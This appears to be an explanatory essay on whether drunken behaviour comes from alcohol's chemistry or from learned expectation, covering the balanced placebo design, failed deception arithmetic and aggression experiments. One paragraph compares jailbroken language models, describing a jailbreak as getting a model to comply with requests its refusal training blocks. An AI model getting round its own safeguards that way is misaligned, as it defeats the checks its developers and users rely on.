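# Drunken behaviour as learned behaviour: alcohol expectancy, cultural norms and the comparison with jailbroken AI models

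## What do people disagree about when they explain drunken behaviour?

People who have drunk enough alcohol sway, slur their words and react slowly. Many also become louder, more affectionate, more quarrelsome or more tearful. Psychologists, anthropologists and physiologists have argued since at least the 1960s about what causes these changes in social behaviour. The common view is that alcohol weakens restraint in the brain, so drinkers show what they already felt. A rival view is that people learn how drunk people act, and that drinking is mostly an occasion to act that way.

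Suppose a man who has always been civil to his host stays civil through two drinks at a dinner party. After the fifth, he tells the table that the house is vulgar and that the host's wife paid for it. The next morning he phones to apologise and explains that he was drunk. Giancola (1999), in *Alcohol*, describes good-tempered people like him who undergo a "transformation of personality" after a few drinks and turn loud, angry and sometimes violent.

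On the disinhibition account, the man had thought the house vulgar for years but was too tactful to say so until alcohol weakened his tact. The other explanation is that he has learned, from watching drunk men and seeing what other people forgive, that drink makes people blunt and that people forgive an insult more readily after five drinks than at breakfast. He feels drunk, so he behaves as he has learned that drunk people behave. His apology fits both explanations, but in the second, knowing that he could make such an apology helped make the insult possible.

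Room and Collins's *Alcohol and Disinhibition* contains the proceedings of a 1981 conference in California on this disagreement. In his introduction, Room describes a defendant in Abscam, an FBI bribery sting, who excused his conduct by saying that he had been drinking "FBI bourbon, big glasses of it".

### What the disinhibition account claims

The disinhibition account holds that alcohol chemically weakens restraint and that the impulses that then appear were already there. Stephen Woods and James Guy Mansfield, who reviewed the physiology for the conference, define disinhibition as the activation of behaviours that various controlling influences normally suppress. In the popular version, alcohol puts the "higher centres" of the brain to sleep and an older, cruder part takes over.

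The anatomy is the weakest part of the theory that alcohol removes restraint. At the conference, the sociologist Harry Levine traced it to John Hughlings Jackson, a nineteenth-century neurologist who thought the nervous system was a stack of evolutionary layers, so that damage to the top layer would expose the animal underneath. Drawing largely on a book by Jonathan Miller, Levine replied that older parts of the brain kept evolving while newer parts grew, so damage makes the brain work worse but doesn't return it to an earlier stage. An anthropologist he telephoned said that if the layered theory were true, drunk people ought to feel reptilian. Levine relied on one book and a few telephone calls, which is too little for a proper review of neurology, and his argument only counts against the layered theory. Alcohol could still weaken restraint even if the parts of the brain evolved together.

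The physiologists were cautious about whether alcohol causes disinhibition. Woods and Mansfield pointed out that alcohol spreads through the whole brain within minutes and alters nerve cells nearly everywhere. They knew of no evidence that cells in the cortex, the usual candidate for the seat of self-control, are especially sensitive to it. They suggested an indirect route through the reticular activating system, a brainstem network that regulates arousal and feeds into the cortex. When asked whether pharmacologists believe that alcohol causes disinhibition, Woods said he could not recall reading one who did.

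Mansfield was more willing to defend the idea because of experiments on rats. Experimenters train a rat both to approach a place and to fear it, and after alcohol the rat goes closer than it otherwise would. The philosopher Herbert Fingarette objected that a rat's trained avoidance and a person's conscience have little in common except that both are called "avoidance". Woods agreed that this was a real difficulty.

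Later laboratory work on people gives the account better support. *Fluctuating Disinhibition*, a review of alcohol and self-control, reports that doses of 0.4 to 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight (roughly two to four American standard drinks for a man of 70 kilograms) impair the ability to hold back a response. The impairment appears at doses too low to disturb general motor performance, which suggests that alcohol affects restraint in particular. In a typical test, people must press a key at one signal and keep still at another, and after 0.65 grams per kilogram they press more often when they should not. It is less clear which kind of restraint alcohol impairs. *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition* states in its title that the impairment is in stopping by one's own decision, not in stopping at a signal.

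There is decent evidence that alcohol weakens some forms of restraint. That evidence gives much less support to the claim that the restraint was holding back a hidden impulse, because nobody thinks the people in these experiments had a long-suppressed wish to press the key.

Another problem for the disinhibition theory is that people sometimes drink without losing restraint. Macmillan's *Factors Influencing Individual Responses to Drugs*, a textbook chapter, discusses a woman called Ellen who had unsafe sex after drinking, although she had taken precautions on earlier occasions when she drank. If alcohol disinhibits, it should have done so then too. A defender of the theory can reply that she drank more this time, or that the temptation was stronger. That may well be right, but a defender who identifies the impulse only after someone has acted on it could explain any outcome.

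### Clumsiness and conduct

People disagree about what explains drunken comportment, which means how people behave socially when drunk, including whom they insult, embrace, hit or confide in. All sides agree that alcohol is a drug and that its physical effects impair balance, speech and reaction time.

Alan Lang, the psychologist who reviewed the experiments for the conference, gives a reason for treating skill and conduct separately. At a given blood alcohol concentration, drinkers of similar experience lose skill in much the same way wherever they are, but social conduct varies from one drinker to the next, and in the same drinker from one place to another. A uniform chemical cause therefore explains the loss of skill more easily than it explains the conduct. Lang also found that people's belief that they had drunk alcohol rarely harmed their performance on tests of skill. He guessed that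 this was because hardly anyone gains by doing badly on a reaction-time test, whereas a drinker may gain a good deal from having an excuse to be rude.

The line between alcohol's physical effects and learned behaviour is not perfectly clear. *The Influence of Placebo Effect on Craving and Cognitive Performance*, a systematic review, includes one experiment in which people reacted more slowly, though no less accurately, because they thought they had drunk alcohol. In another, reaction times did not differ between people given alcohol and people who only believed they had been. Staggering can also be partly an act. The anthropologist Mac Marshall cites an observer in Rarotonga, in the Cook Islands, who several times saw drinkers stop staggering the moment something needed their attention. But at a high enough dose drinkers cannot stop staggering at will, and the distinction holds well enough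 to organise the argument.

### Learned expectation and social permission

In the explanation from learning, an alcohol expectancy is a person's belief about what alcohol does to feelings and conduct. *Antisocial Personality Disorder, Alcohol, and Aggression* gives as common examples the beliefs that drinking makes people less inhibited and more outgoing, and adds that drinkers tend to behave as they expect to. The belief effect is the change in behaviour that comes from thinking one has drunk alcohol, whether or not the drink contained any. Researchers can look for it by giving people a placebo, a drink without alcohol that they take for an alcoholic one. The pharmacological effect is the change that comes from alcohol in the body, whatever the person believes. An ordinary drinker at a party has both effects at once, so watching parties cannot show how much each contributes. Experimenters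 usually separate them with the balanced placebo design, which varies what people drink independently of what they are told.

An expectancy belongs to one person, but a whole village or a generation of students can share a script, which is a learned expectation of how someone in a given state or role behaves. Marshall reports that a young Teton Sioux man, describing his first bottle of beer at fourteen, said he threw his hat away on the way home because he had seen drunks do that and had heard people talk about it. It is unlikely that he had wanted to throw the hat away when sober and had been holding back.

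Permission also matters. Someone who knows how drunks behave may still hold back if he expects to be blamed afterwards. Lang argues that people blame a drunk man less because they can see that drink has impaired his balance and memory, and they assume that it has impaired his self-control too. The drinker knows that they will make this allowance.

The dinner guest may be sincere even if his behaviour is learned. He need not have planned the insult or worked out how much less he would be blamed for it. Lang insists that a learned reaction to drinking can be as real and automatic as a physiological one. Room argues that alcohol itself alters consciousness, and that culture, circumstance and personality then give the altered state its meaning. Marshall, who leans heavily towards learning, thinks that drunken behaviour is clearly a product of both learning and physiology, and that researchers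 need to find out how much each contributes.

He also cautions that "disinhibited" behaviour differs between societies. In some, a drinker breaks the rules by hitting someone, while in others he does so by joking with a relative he must never joke with. An observer who counts only fights and sexual advances will miss the joking.

### The attention account

A third explanation, called the attention account or alcohol myopia, is that alcohol narrows a person's attention to the most obvious cues in a situation. The drinker acts on those cues and is less influenced by fainter or more distant considerations, such as tomorrow's embarrassment. This explanation still attributes the behaviour mainly to the drug, but it doesn't assume a hidden impulse.

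*Alcohol Myopia Revisited* credits the 1990 alcohol myopia model to Claude Steele and Robert Josephs and applies it to aggression, risky sex, drink-driving and overeating. In an earlier version, from *Alcohol and social behavior I* (1985), alcohol impairs the thinking that restraint requires, such as foreseeing bad consequences and recalling one's own standards. On this view, the dinner guest's remark may not have reflected a long-held opinion. The host said something irritating, and the guest was so focused on his irritation that he didn't think of their years of friendship.

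The disinhibition and attention accounts make different predictions when the most obvious cue favours good behaviour. According to MacDonald, Fong and colleagues (2000), in *Alcohol Myopia and Condom Use*, disinhibition predicts that intoxicated people will lean towards risk whatever the cues around them. The attention account predicts that their behaviour will depend on those cues. *Alcohol and Violence in the Emergency Room* notes that drinking need not lead to aggression if the obvious response to a provocation is a peaceable one.

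### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations predict the same behaviour from the ordinary drunk, who has had alcohol, knows it, and lives among people who expect him to misbehave. Their predictions differ in less ordinary cases.

| Explanation | He wrongly thinks he has drunk | He has drunk without knowing it | He drinks where people expect calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinhibition | Behaves as he does sober | Restraint slips and his impulses show | Impulses show anyway |
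| Learned expectation and permission | Behaves as he expects a drunk person to | Clumsier, but socially much as he is sober | Stays calm |
| Attention | Behaves as he does sober | Follows whatever cue is most obvious | Calm while the obvious cues are calm |

If a man becomes rude after drinking tonic water that he believes is alcoholic, alcohol can't be the only cause of drunken behaviour. Lang raised this objection against theories of impaired thinking in general, because they require alcohol in the body and belief effects appear without it. The attention theorists' answer is in *Alcohol and social behavior I*, which accepts from the start that beliefs about alcohol change behaviour and offers impaired thinking as an account of what alcohol itself contributes. Belief effects therefore show that expectation is one cause of drunken behaviour, but not whether it is the only one.

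Someone who drinks alcohol without knowing it is the harder test for the explanation from learning. If he picks a fight, no expectation about alcohol can have prompted it, and he can't have had drunkenness in mind as an excuse. But it is hard to give people alcohol without their noticing, and *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition* left this group out for that reason. The difficulty is greatest where the test would matter most, because someone who has had enough alcohol to stagger will probably guess what was in the glass, and his expectations can then affect his behaviour.

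The other two explanations might also account for calm drinkers in a calm society, who seem to be strong evidence for learning. Woods and Mansfield observe that populations differ in the numbers of some receptors, the sites on cells to which drugs and hormones bind, so one people might in principle react to alcohol differently from another. This could explain a difference between two societies, but not why one man drinks quietly at a ceremony and brawls in a tavern the same week. The attention account can explain his behaviour, since the ceremony and the tavern offer different cues. To separate it from the explanation by learning, someone would have to provoke the calm drinker. If alcohol has narrowed his attention to the insult, he should hit back more readily than he would sober, even where custom requires drunk people to be gentle.

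Good behaviour after drinking can also have more than one explanation. *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* reports that people who had drunk alcohol were quicker to help when others were present. Perhaps they were so focused on the person in trouble that they did not notice nobody else was helping. Or they may have expected alcohol to make them bold, and known they could blame it if they embarrassed themselves.

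The question of whether behaviour is released or performed also arises for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Developers train a model on an enormous quantity of human writing, then train it to refuse certain requests. A jailbroken model is one that someone has got to comply with those requests anyway, and its answers can be startlingly different from its usual ones. One explanation is that the refusal training had suppressed this behaviour and the jailbreak released it. The other is that the model is performing a character it learned from human writing, where unrestrained machines are common. As with the dinner guest, the behaviour alone fits either explanation.

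## How can an experiment separate alcohol from the belief that one has drunk it?

To separate the effect of alcohol from the effect of believing one has drunk it, an experimenter has to deceive people about their drinks. Some must drink alcohol that they think is tonic water, and others the reverse. Marlatt, Demming and Reid did this in *Loss-of-control drinking in alcoholics* (1973), and their result made the method popular.

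The researchers were studying why alcoholics who take one drink so often go on to take many. According to Miller (1995), in *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics*, the dominant view at the time was that alcoholism is a disease whose main symptom is loss of control. On this view, once alcohol enters an alcoholic's body, a physical reaction makes him keep drinking. This resembles the disinhibition account, in which a chemical also switches off self-control. If the disease view is right, an alcoholic should lose control whether or not he knows that his glass contains alcohol.

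### The taste test of 1973

The researchers recruited alcoholics who were still drinking, and social drinkers for comparison. They asked each person to taste three supposedly different drinks, as much of each as they liked, and rate them on adjectives such as "sweet" and "strong". The ratings were a cover story for measuring how much each person drank. The researchers expected that people would not drink as they normally did if they knew their intake was being measured.

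Half of the participants heard that their drinks contained vodka and tonic, and the other half heard that theirs contained only tonic. In each half, some people got vodka and tonic and the rest got plain tonic. The experiment included two kinds of drinker, so there were eight groups.

Among both alcoholics and social drinkers, people who thought they were drinking vodka drank more than people who thought they were drinking tonic, and the gap was larger among the alcoholics. Whether the drinks actually contained vodka made no significant difference to how much either group drank. If the disease theory were correct, alcoholics who were given vodka but told it was tonic should have drunk heavily, but they did not. Afterwards, people estimated how much alcohol their drinks contained. Their estimates depended on what the researchers had told them, which suggests that most of them believed it.

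The experiment is good evidence that belief affects how much people drink. It is weaker evidence that alcohol has no effect, since a real effect could be too small for an experiment with eight groups to detect. William Miller reports that a direct replication with dependent drinkers gave the same result. He also reports that in 1982 Stockwell and colleagues found an exception among severely dependent drinkers, for whom the actual presence of alcohol did predict craving. The disease theory may therefore be partly right about severely dependent drinkers, the people it was mainly meant to explain.

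### Four groups and two lies

Marlatt and his colleagues used the balanced placebo design. Drug researchers had already varied the drug and the instructions independently in the early 1960s, but the design became common in alcohol research only after 1973.

| | Told the drink is alcohol | Told the drink is tonic |
|---|---|---|
| **Gets alcohol** | Alcohol and belief, as in ordinary drinking | Alcohol without the belief (the "antiplacebo" group) |
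| **Gets tonic** | Belief without the alcohol (the placebo group) | Neither (the control group) |

An ordinary drug trial would not serve the same purpose, because participants know that they may get either the drug or a placebo and are unsure which they have taken. In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) count it as an advantage of the balanced design that the two groups that are told the truth resemble real life, where people know what they are taking.

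Misleading participants about their drinks takes some preparation. Colloff and Flowe (2016), in *The effects of acute alcohol intoxication on the cognitive mechanisms*, used the design to study memory for faces in 100 young women. They calculated each woman's dose from her height and weight, aiming at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.06 per cent, and mixed one part vodka with five parts tonic in a separate room. Every cup, including those of plain tonic, had a vodka-soaked lime in it and vodka round the rim, so the women could learn little from the smell. The cups were labelled "Vodka & Tonic" or "Tonic Water", and the researcher who served them did not know what they held. The researchers breathalysed all the women and told them that everyone was tested, whatever she had drunk, so that a woman who thought she had drunk tonic would not infer otherwise from the test.

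Other laboratories use sight and taste to convince the placebo group that they are drinking alcohol. In *Empirically based comparisons of the reliability and validity of common quantification approaches*, a 2015 study, the experimenters poured water from a vodka bottle while the participant watched. They had also misted the drink with alcohol out of sight and floated two millilitres on top, so that the first sip tasted of alcohol.

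### What the group averages measure

Suppose that observers rate how rude each participant is on a scale from 0 to 10. The following averages are invented.

| | Told alcohol | Told tonic |
|---|---|---|
| **Got alcohol** | 6 | 4 |
| **Got tonic** | 5 | 3 |

The belief effect is the difference between people told they had alcohol and people told they had tonic when both got the same drink. In this example, it is 6 − 4 = 2 among those who got alcohol and 5 − 3 = 2 among those who got tonic, so the average is 2. The pharmacological effect is the difference between people who got alcohol and people who got tonic when both were told the same thing. It is 6 − 5 = 1 among those told they had alcohol and 4 − 3 = 1 among those told they had tonic, so the average is 1, half the belief effect.

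The design also lets researchers measure the interaction, which is the effect of belief in people who drank alcohol minus its effect in people who did not: (6 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 0. Zero means that the effects of alcohol and belief add up. A positive result would mean that belief had a larger effect on people who had drunk alcohol, perhaps because the warmth and dizziness convinced them that they were drunk. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response*, a 2011 review, describes the balanced design as a way to test whether responses to a drug and to a placebo add up, an assumption many trials rely on.

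This arithmetic assumes that people believe the lies. Suppose that half of each deceived group see through the lie and behave as if they had been told the truth. In the placebo group, half still score 5 and the other half, who realise that they have plain tonic, score 3, so the average falls to 4. In the antiplacebo group, half still score 4 and the other half, who realise that they have had alcohol, score 6, so the average rises to 5.

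| | Told alcohol | Told tonic |
|---|---|---|
| **Got alcohol** | 6 | 5 |
| **Got tonic** | 4 | 3 |

The estimated belief effect is now 1 (6 − 5 and 4 − 3), and the estimated pharmacological effect is 2 (6 − 4 and 5 − 3). The two estimates have swapped, although alcohol and belief affect people just as before. The interaction is still zero, so the researcher could not detect the swap from the averages.

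The same thing happens to a lesser degree when fewer people see through the lies. If the true belief effect is *B*, the true pharmacological effect is *A*, and a share *s* of each deceived group finds out, the experiment will show a belief effect of *B*(1 − *s*) and a pharmacological effect of *A* + *sB*. It therefore underestimates the belief effect by *sB* and overestimates the pharmacological effect by the same amount.

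Failed deception makes the effect of belief look smaller than it is, so it is no reason to dismiss a belief effect that an experiment does find. A study that finds a pharmacological effect but no belief effect is more doubtful, because some of the effect it attributes to alcohol may come from participants guessing what they had drunk.

### How often drinkers find out

Colloff and Flowe asked each woman at the end what she thought she had drunk. Of the women given tonic but told it was vodka, 73 per cent believed they had drunk alcohol, while only 31 per cent of those given vodka but told it was tonic believed they had drunk none. The deception therefore failed for 27 per cent of the first group and 69 per cent of the second, an average of 48 per cent, which is very close to the half in the invented example.

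With these rates, the invented placebo average would be about 4.5 and the antiplacebo average about 5.4. The belief effect would appear to be 1.04 instead of its true value of 2, and the pharmacological effect 1.96 instead of 1. There would also be a false interaction of about −0.8, as if belief mattered less to people who had really drunk alcohol. The calculation may be off because the women answered at the end, and some may have believed the lie while they were looking at the faces and changed their minds later.

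Convincing people that their vodka is tonic is harder than convincing them that their tonic is vodka, because people who have drunk vodka have to explain why they feel light-headed. Those who have drunk tonic only have to imagine some effects or decide that the drink was weak.

Other researchers have had similar trouble. When Sayette and colleagues (1994) used the design to study anxiety, in *An Evaluation of the Balanced Placebo Design in Alcohol Administration Research*, the lie failed with 44 per cent of the people who were given alcohol but told they would not be. The researchers concluded that there were "serious doubts" about the design even at moderate doses. Lyvers and Maltzman, in *The balanced placebo design* (1991), put ten men and ten women in each of the four groups and gave the drinkers enough vodka for a peak blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent. When people who had been told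 the drink was tonic rated how much alcohol it contained, their ratings reflected the alcohol rather than the instructions. Lyvers and Maltzman state in their subtitle that the effects of alcohol and of instructions "cannot be independently assessed".

Some people do believe an experimenter who tells them that their alcoholic drink contains no alcohol, but the deception limits the dose. Colloff and Flowe note that drinkers commonly notice the alcohol once their blood alcohol concentration passes 0.05 per cent, so an experimenter who wants to keep them deceived has to stay below or close to that level. In one field study they cite, the more heavily intoxicated people in a bar averaged 0.17 per cent. Much of the behaviour that people blame on drink probably happens nearer to that level than to 0.05 per cent.

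About two drinks can be enough to weaken a person's ability to hold back a response, so an experiment at the usual doses can fairly test whether two or three drinks change conduct when the drinker doesn't know they contain alcohol. If the experiment finds no change, we can't infer from that what eight drinks would do.

A low dose limits the drug's effect, which makes belief look more important by comparison. A higher dose allows a larger effect, but drinkers then know what they have had, and the failed deception biases the results in the opposite direction.

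### Guessing what the experimenter wants

A belief effect in the laboratory may also come from participants doing what they think the experimenter expects, rather than from their beliefs about alcohol. Suppose a psychologist hands a student a drink, says that it is vodka, and then brings in somebody who insults him. The student can work out that the psychologist is interested in how drinkers respond to insults, and if he is obliging, he may answer more sharply than he would in a bar. Psychologists call this experimenter demand. It would raise the scores of everybody told "alcohol", and researchers would count that increase as a belief effect.

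Knight, Barbaree and Boland (1986) sought to assess how much demand contributes to the belief effects. In a reply, *Alcohol and the Balanced-Placebo Design*, Collins and Searles (1988) argued that the method did not adequately test the question and that the interpretation covered issues the experiment had not addressed. If they were right, nobody had yet shown whether demand produces these effects.

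Demand is a smaller worry when participants do not know what the experimenter is measuring. The 1973 taste test was clever because it hid its purpose. A man who thinks he is there to judge sweetness has no reason to drink more to please the experimenter. Researchers still check whether the disguise holds. *The ad-libitum alcohol 'taste test'*, a 2015 pooled analysis of many such tests, includes data on whether participants had guessed the purpose. It also includes an experiment in which the researchers made some participants more aware of the purpose than others, expecting them to drink less. A test of rudeness or aggression is harder to disguise than a test of drinking, because the participant will almost certainly notice the insult.

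If drunken behaviour is learned, a further complication is that a student who acts drunk for a psychologist is doing much the same thing as a real drunk, though his performance may end when he leaves the laboratory. Testing whether people behave differently when they think nobody is watching would separate the two better than any questionnaire about what they guessed.

### What a placebo leaves out

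The placebo group, which the table above describes as having belief without alcohol, probably believes it has drunk less than the group that really drank. Someone who has had three real vodkas feels their effects and concludes that he has had a lot. Someone who has had three glasses of tonic may accept that there was vodka in them but conclude that there wasn't much. Researchers call a participant's belief about how much alcohol he has drunk his dosage-set, and Martin and Sayette wrote a 1993 paper on the limitations of attempts to manipulate it. If people given tonic think they have drunk only a little, the effect of belief measured among them would be smaller than if they thought themselves properly drunk.

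Experimenters also differ in what they tell participants about the dose. Colloff and Flowe did not mention a dose to the women who were told they were drinking vodka. In the 2015 study that used the vodka bottle, placebo participants were told they would get a moderately impairing dose and reach an alcohol concentration of about 0.08 per cent. The two placebo groups may well have had rather different beliefs about how much alcohol they had drunk.

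Another difficulty is that people who often drink alcohol learn to associate its taste and smell with its effects, and their bodies may start to react to the taste alone, often in a way that counteracts the drug. *Expectation versus conditioning in human tolerance to alcohol*, a dissertation, argues that placebo drinks have triggered these conditioned responses in balanced placebo experiments, so researchers have confused what participants expect with what their bodies have learned. The dissertation tried to separate the two by giving social drinkers either vodka and tonic or tonic alone over four laboratory sessions. If its argument is right, the difference between the placebo group and the control group is partly a bodily reflex that doesn't depend on what participants believe about alcohol.

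Testa and colleagues re-examined the placebo condition in a 2006 paper on understanding expectancy effects. One reason to do so is that people who expect to be impaired may try harder to compensate. A placebo drinker is sober enough to do this, while someone who has drunk alcohol might try and fail. A woman who wrongly thinks she is drunk could therefore behave more carefully than she would if she were drunk or knew she was sober.

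### Partial repairs

The most common fix is to leave out the antiplacebo group, because the deception fails most often there. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments*, a 2013 study of 45 men, left it out for ethical reasons and states that the placebo group is enough to separate the physiological effects from the psychological ones. That would be true in the first invented example, where alcohol minus placebo gives the pharmacological effect (6 − 5 = 1) and placebo minus control gives the belief effect (5 − 3 = 2).

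But three groups cannot show an interaction. The researcher measures the effect of belief only in people who drank tonic, and has to assume that it is the same in people who drank alcohol. Dropping the fourth group also doesn't solve the problem of disbelief. If half of the placebo group realise that they drank only tonic, the group's average falls to 4 and the two estimates swap, just as they did with four groups.

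Assefi and Garry (2003) used an even smaller design in *Alcohol Placebos and Misinformation*. They gave everybody plain tonic and told some people that it was vodka and tonic. This isolates the effect of the instruction without giving anyone a drug. Because nobody drinks alcohol, though, it cannot show whether belief has a larger or smaller effect than alcohol does. *Distinguishing caffeine expectancy from pharmacological effects*, a 2026 review, makes the same criticism of caffeine experiments that test expectancy alone.

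Some researchers try to convince the fourth group that they drank no alcohol by giving them another explanation for feeling strange. In *Improving credibility of instructions in the balanced placebo design*, Epps, Monk and colleagues (1998) told 42 people with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.055 per cent that they had drunk no alcohol. They told some that a second drug, which was a sham, might make them feel drunk, told others that a display of briefly flashed images might do so, and gave the rest no explanation. But a person who believes the story about the sham drug now has a belief about that drug's effects, and he might think it excuses his behaviour, as alcohol would.

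Another approach is to hide which drug people are getting. In *Alternative substance paradigm*, King, McNamara and Conrad gave 182 social drinkers a placebo, a low dose of alcohol (0.4 grams per kilogram) and a high dose (0.8 grams per kilogram) over three sessions. Neither the participants nor the staff knew which was given in each session. This is meant to weaken beliefs about alcohol so that the drug's own effect is easier to see. Since nobody is led to believe firmly that they have drunk alcohol, the method is much less useful for measuring the effect of that belief.

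Disguising the alcohol better would be the most direct way to separate the two. In *Intoxication without anticipation*, McNeill, Monk and colleagues (2021) masked grain alcohol in a new way and assigned 100 people to the four groups. Alcohol impaired their ability to hold back responses more than belief did. Belief, but not alcohol, biased their attention more towards things connected with drinking. Both increased craving, but alcohol had the larger effect. When people were then free to drink, those who had already had alcohol drank more, whether or not they knew they had had it. Those who only believed they had had alcohol did not drink more.

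That last result is close to the reverse of what Marlatt and his colleagues found, but both could be true. The experiments had different participants, and they tested different beliefs. In 1973 the instructions concerned the drinks that people were tasting, whereas McNeill and colleagues measured what people drank after an earlier drink. Expecting the glass in front of you to contain vodka is a different kind of reason to drink from believing that the previous glass did. Together, the results are a good argument against treating the 1973 experiment as proof that the chemical doesn't matter. However, the later study gives the disinhibition account only limited support. Alcohol weakened people's restraint, but this did not explain why they drank more, while a rise in craving explained part of the increase.

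Whichever design researchers use, they can ask participants what they believed they had drunk. In *Alcohol‐Induced Disinhibition of Facial Responses to Pain*, a 2025 study, each session ended with the question "Do you think you have received alcohol in this session?" The answers help show how far to trust the estimates of alcohol's effect and belief's effect, but they don't provide an easy way to correct them. Analysing only the participants who were deceived would understate alcohol's effect, because people who don't notice a blood alcohol level of 0.06 per cent are likely to be those it affects least. It would also lose the benefit of random assignment, which made the groups comparable.

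### Permission to deceive

In the balanced design, staff tell two of the four groups something false, whereas in an ordinary placebo trial they withhold information. Defenders of the design have said that it involves no more deception than any study with a placebo. Franklin Miller and colleagues reject this because participants in an ordinary placebo trial are truthfully told that they will get one or the other. They argue that lying takes away a person's chance to make a fully informed decision about taking part, and that explaining everything afterwards may reduce the harm but does not restore that choice.

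They wrote mainly about patients, who have more reason than student volunteers to expect the truth from the people treating them. Alcohol also makes the antiplacebo condition physically dangerous, because someone who thinks she is sober may decide to drive. Colloff and Flowe kept the women who had drunk alcohol in the laboratory until their alcohol concentration fell below 0.02 per cent.

Franklin Miller and colleagues propose "authorized deception". Before people agree to take part, they learn that the researchers will misdescribe some aspect of the study and will explain it at the end. One objection is that this makes participants suspicious. In a balanced placebo experiment, when participants see through a lie, part of the effect of belief is wrongly attributed to the drug. The available evidence is mildly reassuring. Holmes and Bennett falsely told psychology students to expect painful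 electric shocks, and those who had heard that experimenters sometimes deceive people were as anxious as those who had not. But those students had heard only that a few experiments involve deception, which is a much weaker warning than being told that the experiment they are about to join will deceive them.

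## Does believing one has drunk make people more aggressive?

In *Effects of alcohol on aggression in male social drinkers* (1975), Lang, Goeckner, Adesso and Marlatt used the balanced design to study aggression. They reported that men who thought they had drunk alcohol gave another person stronger electric shocks than men who thought they had drunk tonic, regardless of what they had actually drunk. Textbooks still teach this result, but most later experiments have found that alcohol itself affects aggression more than the belief that one has drunk it.

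### The shock experiment of 1975

The participants were men who drank heavily in company. The researchers measured aggression with a version of a procedure published by the psychologist Buss in 1961. Bushman and Cooper (1990), in *Effects of Alcohol on Human Aggression*, describe how it usually works. The participant thinks he is in a study of punishment and learning. A rigged lottery makes him the teacher and a confederate of the researchers the learner. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the teacher punishes him with an electric shock, using buttons to choose its strength and duration. Stronger and longer shocks count as more aggression.

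The researchers provoked some of the men first and left others alone. According to Oxford University Press's *Alcohol and Aggression*, the men who expected alcohol gave stronger shocks whether or not they had been provoked. So the placebo group, who had drunk only tonic, gave stronger shocks than the antiplacebo group, who had drunk alcohol without knowing it. If alcohol released aggression chemically, the antiplacebo group should have given the stronger shocks. Lang and his colleagues concluded that the men's expectations about drinking had made them aggressive.

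The dose makes this harder to interpret. In *Alcohol and Aggression*, Zeichner's 1978 McGill University thesis, the drinkers got 1.3 millilitres of pure alcohol per kilogram of body weight. That is about one gram per kilogram, or five American standard drinks for a 70-kilogram man, and few people could drink that much and still think it was tonic. If the antiplacebo men had guessed, and had then behaved like the men who knowingly drank alcohol, they would have given equally strong shocks. Their shocks were weaker, so perhaps they did believe they were drinking tonic.

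Taylor and Leonard, two psychologists who ran many experiments of this kind, offered another explanation in 1983. They argued that a man who realises the experimenter lied about his drink becomes suspicious of everything else and holds back. The antiplacebo men may have been gentle because they were wary, and the analysis would have attributed their restraint to belief. The earlier calculation, in which failed deception always makes the effect of belief look weaker, assumed that people who see through the lie act as if they had been told the truth. If they become cautious instead, failed deception can make the effect look stronger.

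Zeichner objected instead that a teacher in this procedure may think he is helping the learner, so pressing a high button could reflect conscientiousness as much as hostility.

### Experiments in which alcohol mattered more

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Gustafson also used a balanced design, and both groups that drank alcohol were more aggressive than both groups that drank tonic. Problems with the deception prevented a test of the drug's effect on its own, so this result cannot establish that the drug, rather than the belief, increased aggression. If participants who were given alcohol without being told worked out what it was, both aggressive groups had drunk alcohol and believed they had, and either the alcohol or the belief could have caused the difference.

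In *Alcohol and Aggression*, Gustafson (1992) randomly assigned thirty men to drink alcohol or tonic. The men given alcohol were more aggressive, whether or not their opponent provoked them. Their dose was slightly lower than the one Zeichner reports for the 1975 experiment. Because there were only two groups, the experiment could not show whether the alcohol or the belief that they had drunk it was responsible.

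Zeichner's own two experiments are more comparable to the 1975 one, because he used a modified Buss machine and almost the same dose. Men who drank alcohol were more aggressive than both a placebo group and a group who knew they were sober. In the first experiment, the men heard unpleasant tones, which for some of them depended on the shocks they gave. In the second, the intent behind the tones was either neutral or malicious. Men who had not drunk alcohol, including the placebo group, adjusted their shocks to these circumstances, while the drunk men shocked equally hard in all of them.

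That is roughly what the attention account predicts, since the drunk men reacted to the unpleasant noise and ignored what it meant. The size of the dose also cannot explain why Lang and his colleagues found no effect of alcohol, because Zeichner found a large one with the same amount.

### Bushman and Cooper's four comparisons

Bushman and Cooper pooled the results of 30 experiments on male social drinkers in a meta-analysis. They measured differences between groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals within a group vary. A difference of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. The last column below covers only the experiments that used the full balanced design. The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals, which indicate how uncertain each average is.

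| Groups compared | What the comparison can show | Studies | Difference in aggression | Balanced designs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and control | Alcohol and belief together | 10 | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.14 (−0.09 to 0.36) |
| Alcohol and placebo | Alcohol, in people who think they have drunk it | 24 | 0.61 (0.51 to 0.70) | 0.31 (0.09 to 0.54) |
| Antiplacebo and control | Alcohol, in people who think they have not | 4 | 0.06 (−0.17 to 0.29) | 0.06 (−0.17 to 0.29) |
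| Placebo and control | Belief without alcohol | 6 | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.29) | −0.13 (−0.35 to 0.10) |

Bushman and Cooper think the first comparison gives the best estimate of alcohol's effect, because people outside laboratories know what they are drinking and neither group has to believe a lie. A difference of 0.25 is modest. A randomly chosen drinker would be more aggressive than a randomly chosen sober man about 57 times in 100.

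The difference of 0.61 in the second row is unexpectedly larger than the one in the first. Both groups in the second row thought they had drunk alcohol, so any effect of belief should cancel out and make the difference smaller. A larger difference makes sense only if the men given a placebo were less aggressive than men who knew they were sober. In the experiments that included all three groups, the placebo men were slightly less aggressive, by 0.10, although that could be chance. Their bodies may have reacted against the taste of alcohol, or they may have suspected a trick because they did not feel drunk.

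The positive figure for belief in the fourth row is probably due largely to one study. Alioto (1974) gave every participant an inert substance, and those who expected alcohol were the most aggressive, while those who expected marijuana were the least. The difference between placebo and control averaged 1.03, far larger than in any other study. Without this study, the pooled results give no evidence that believing one has drunk increases aggression.

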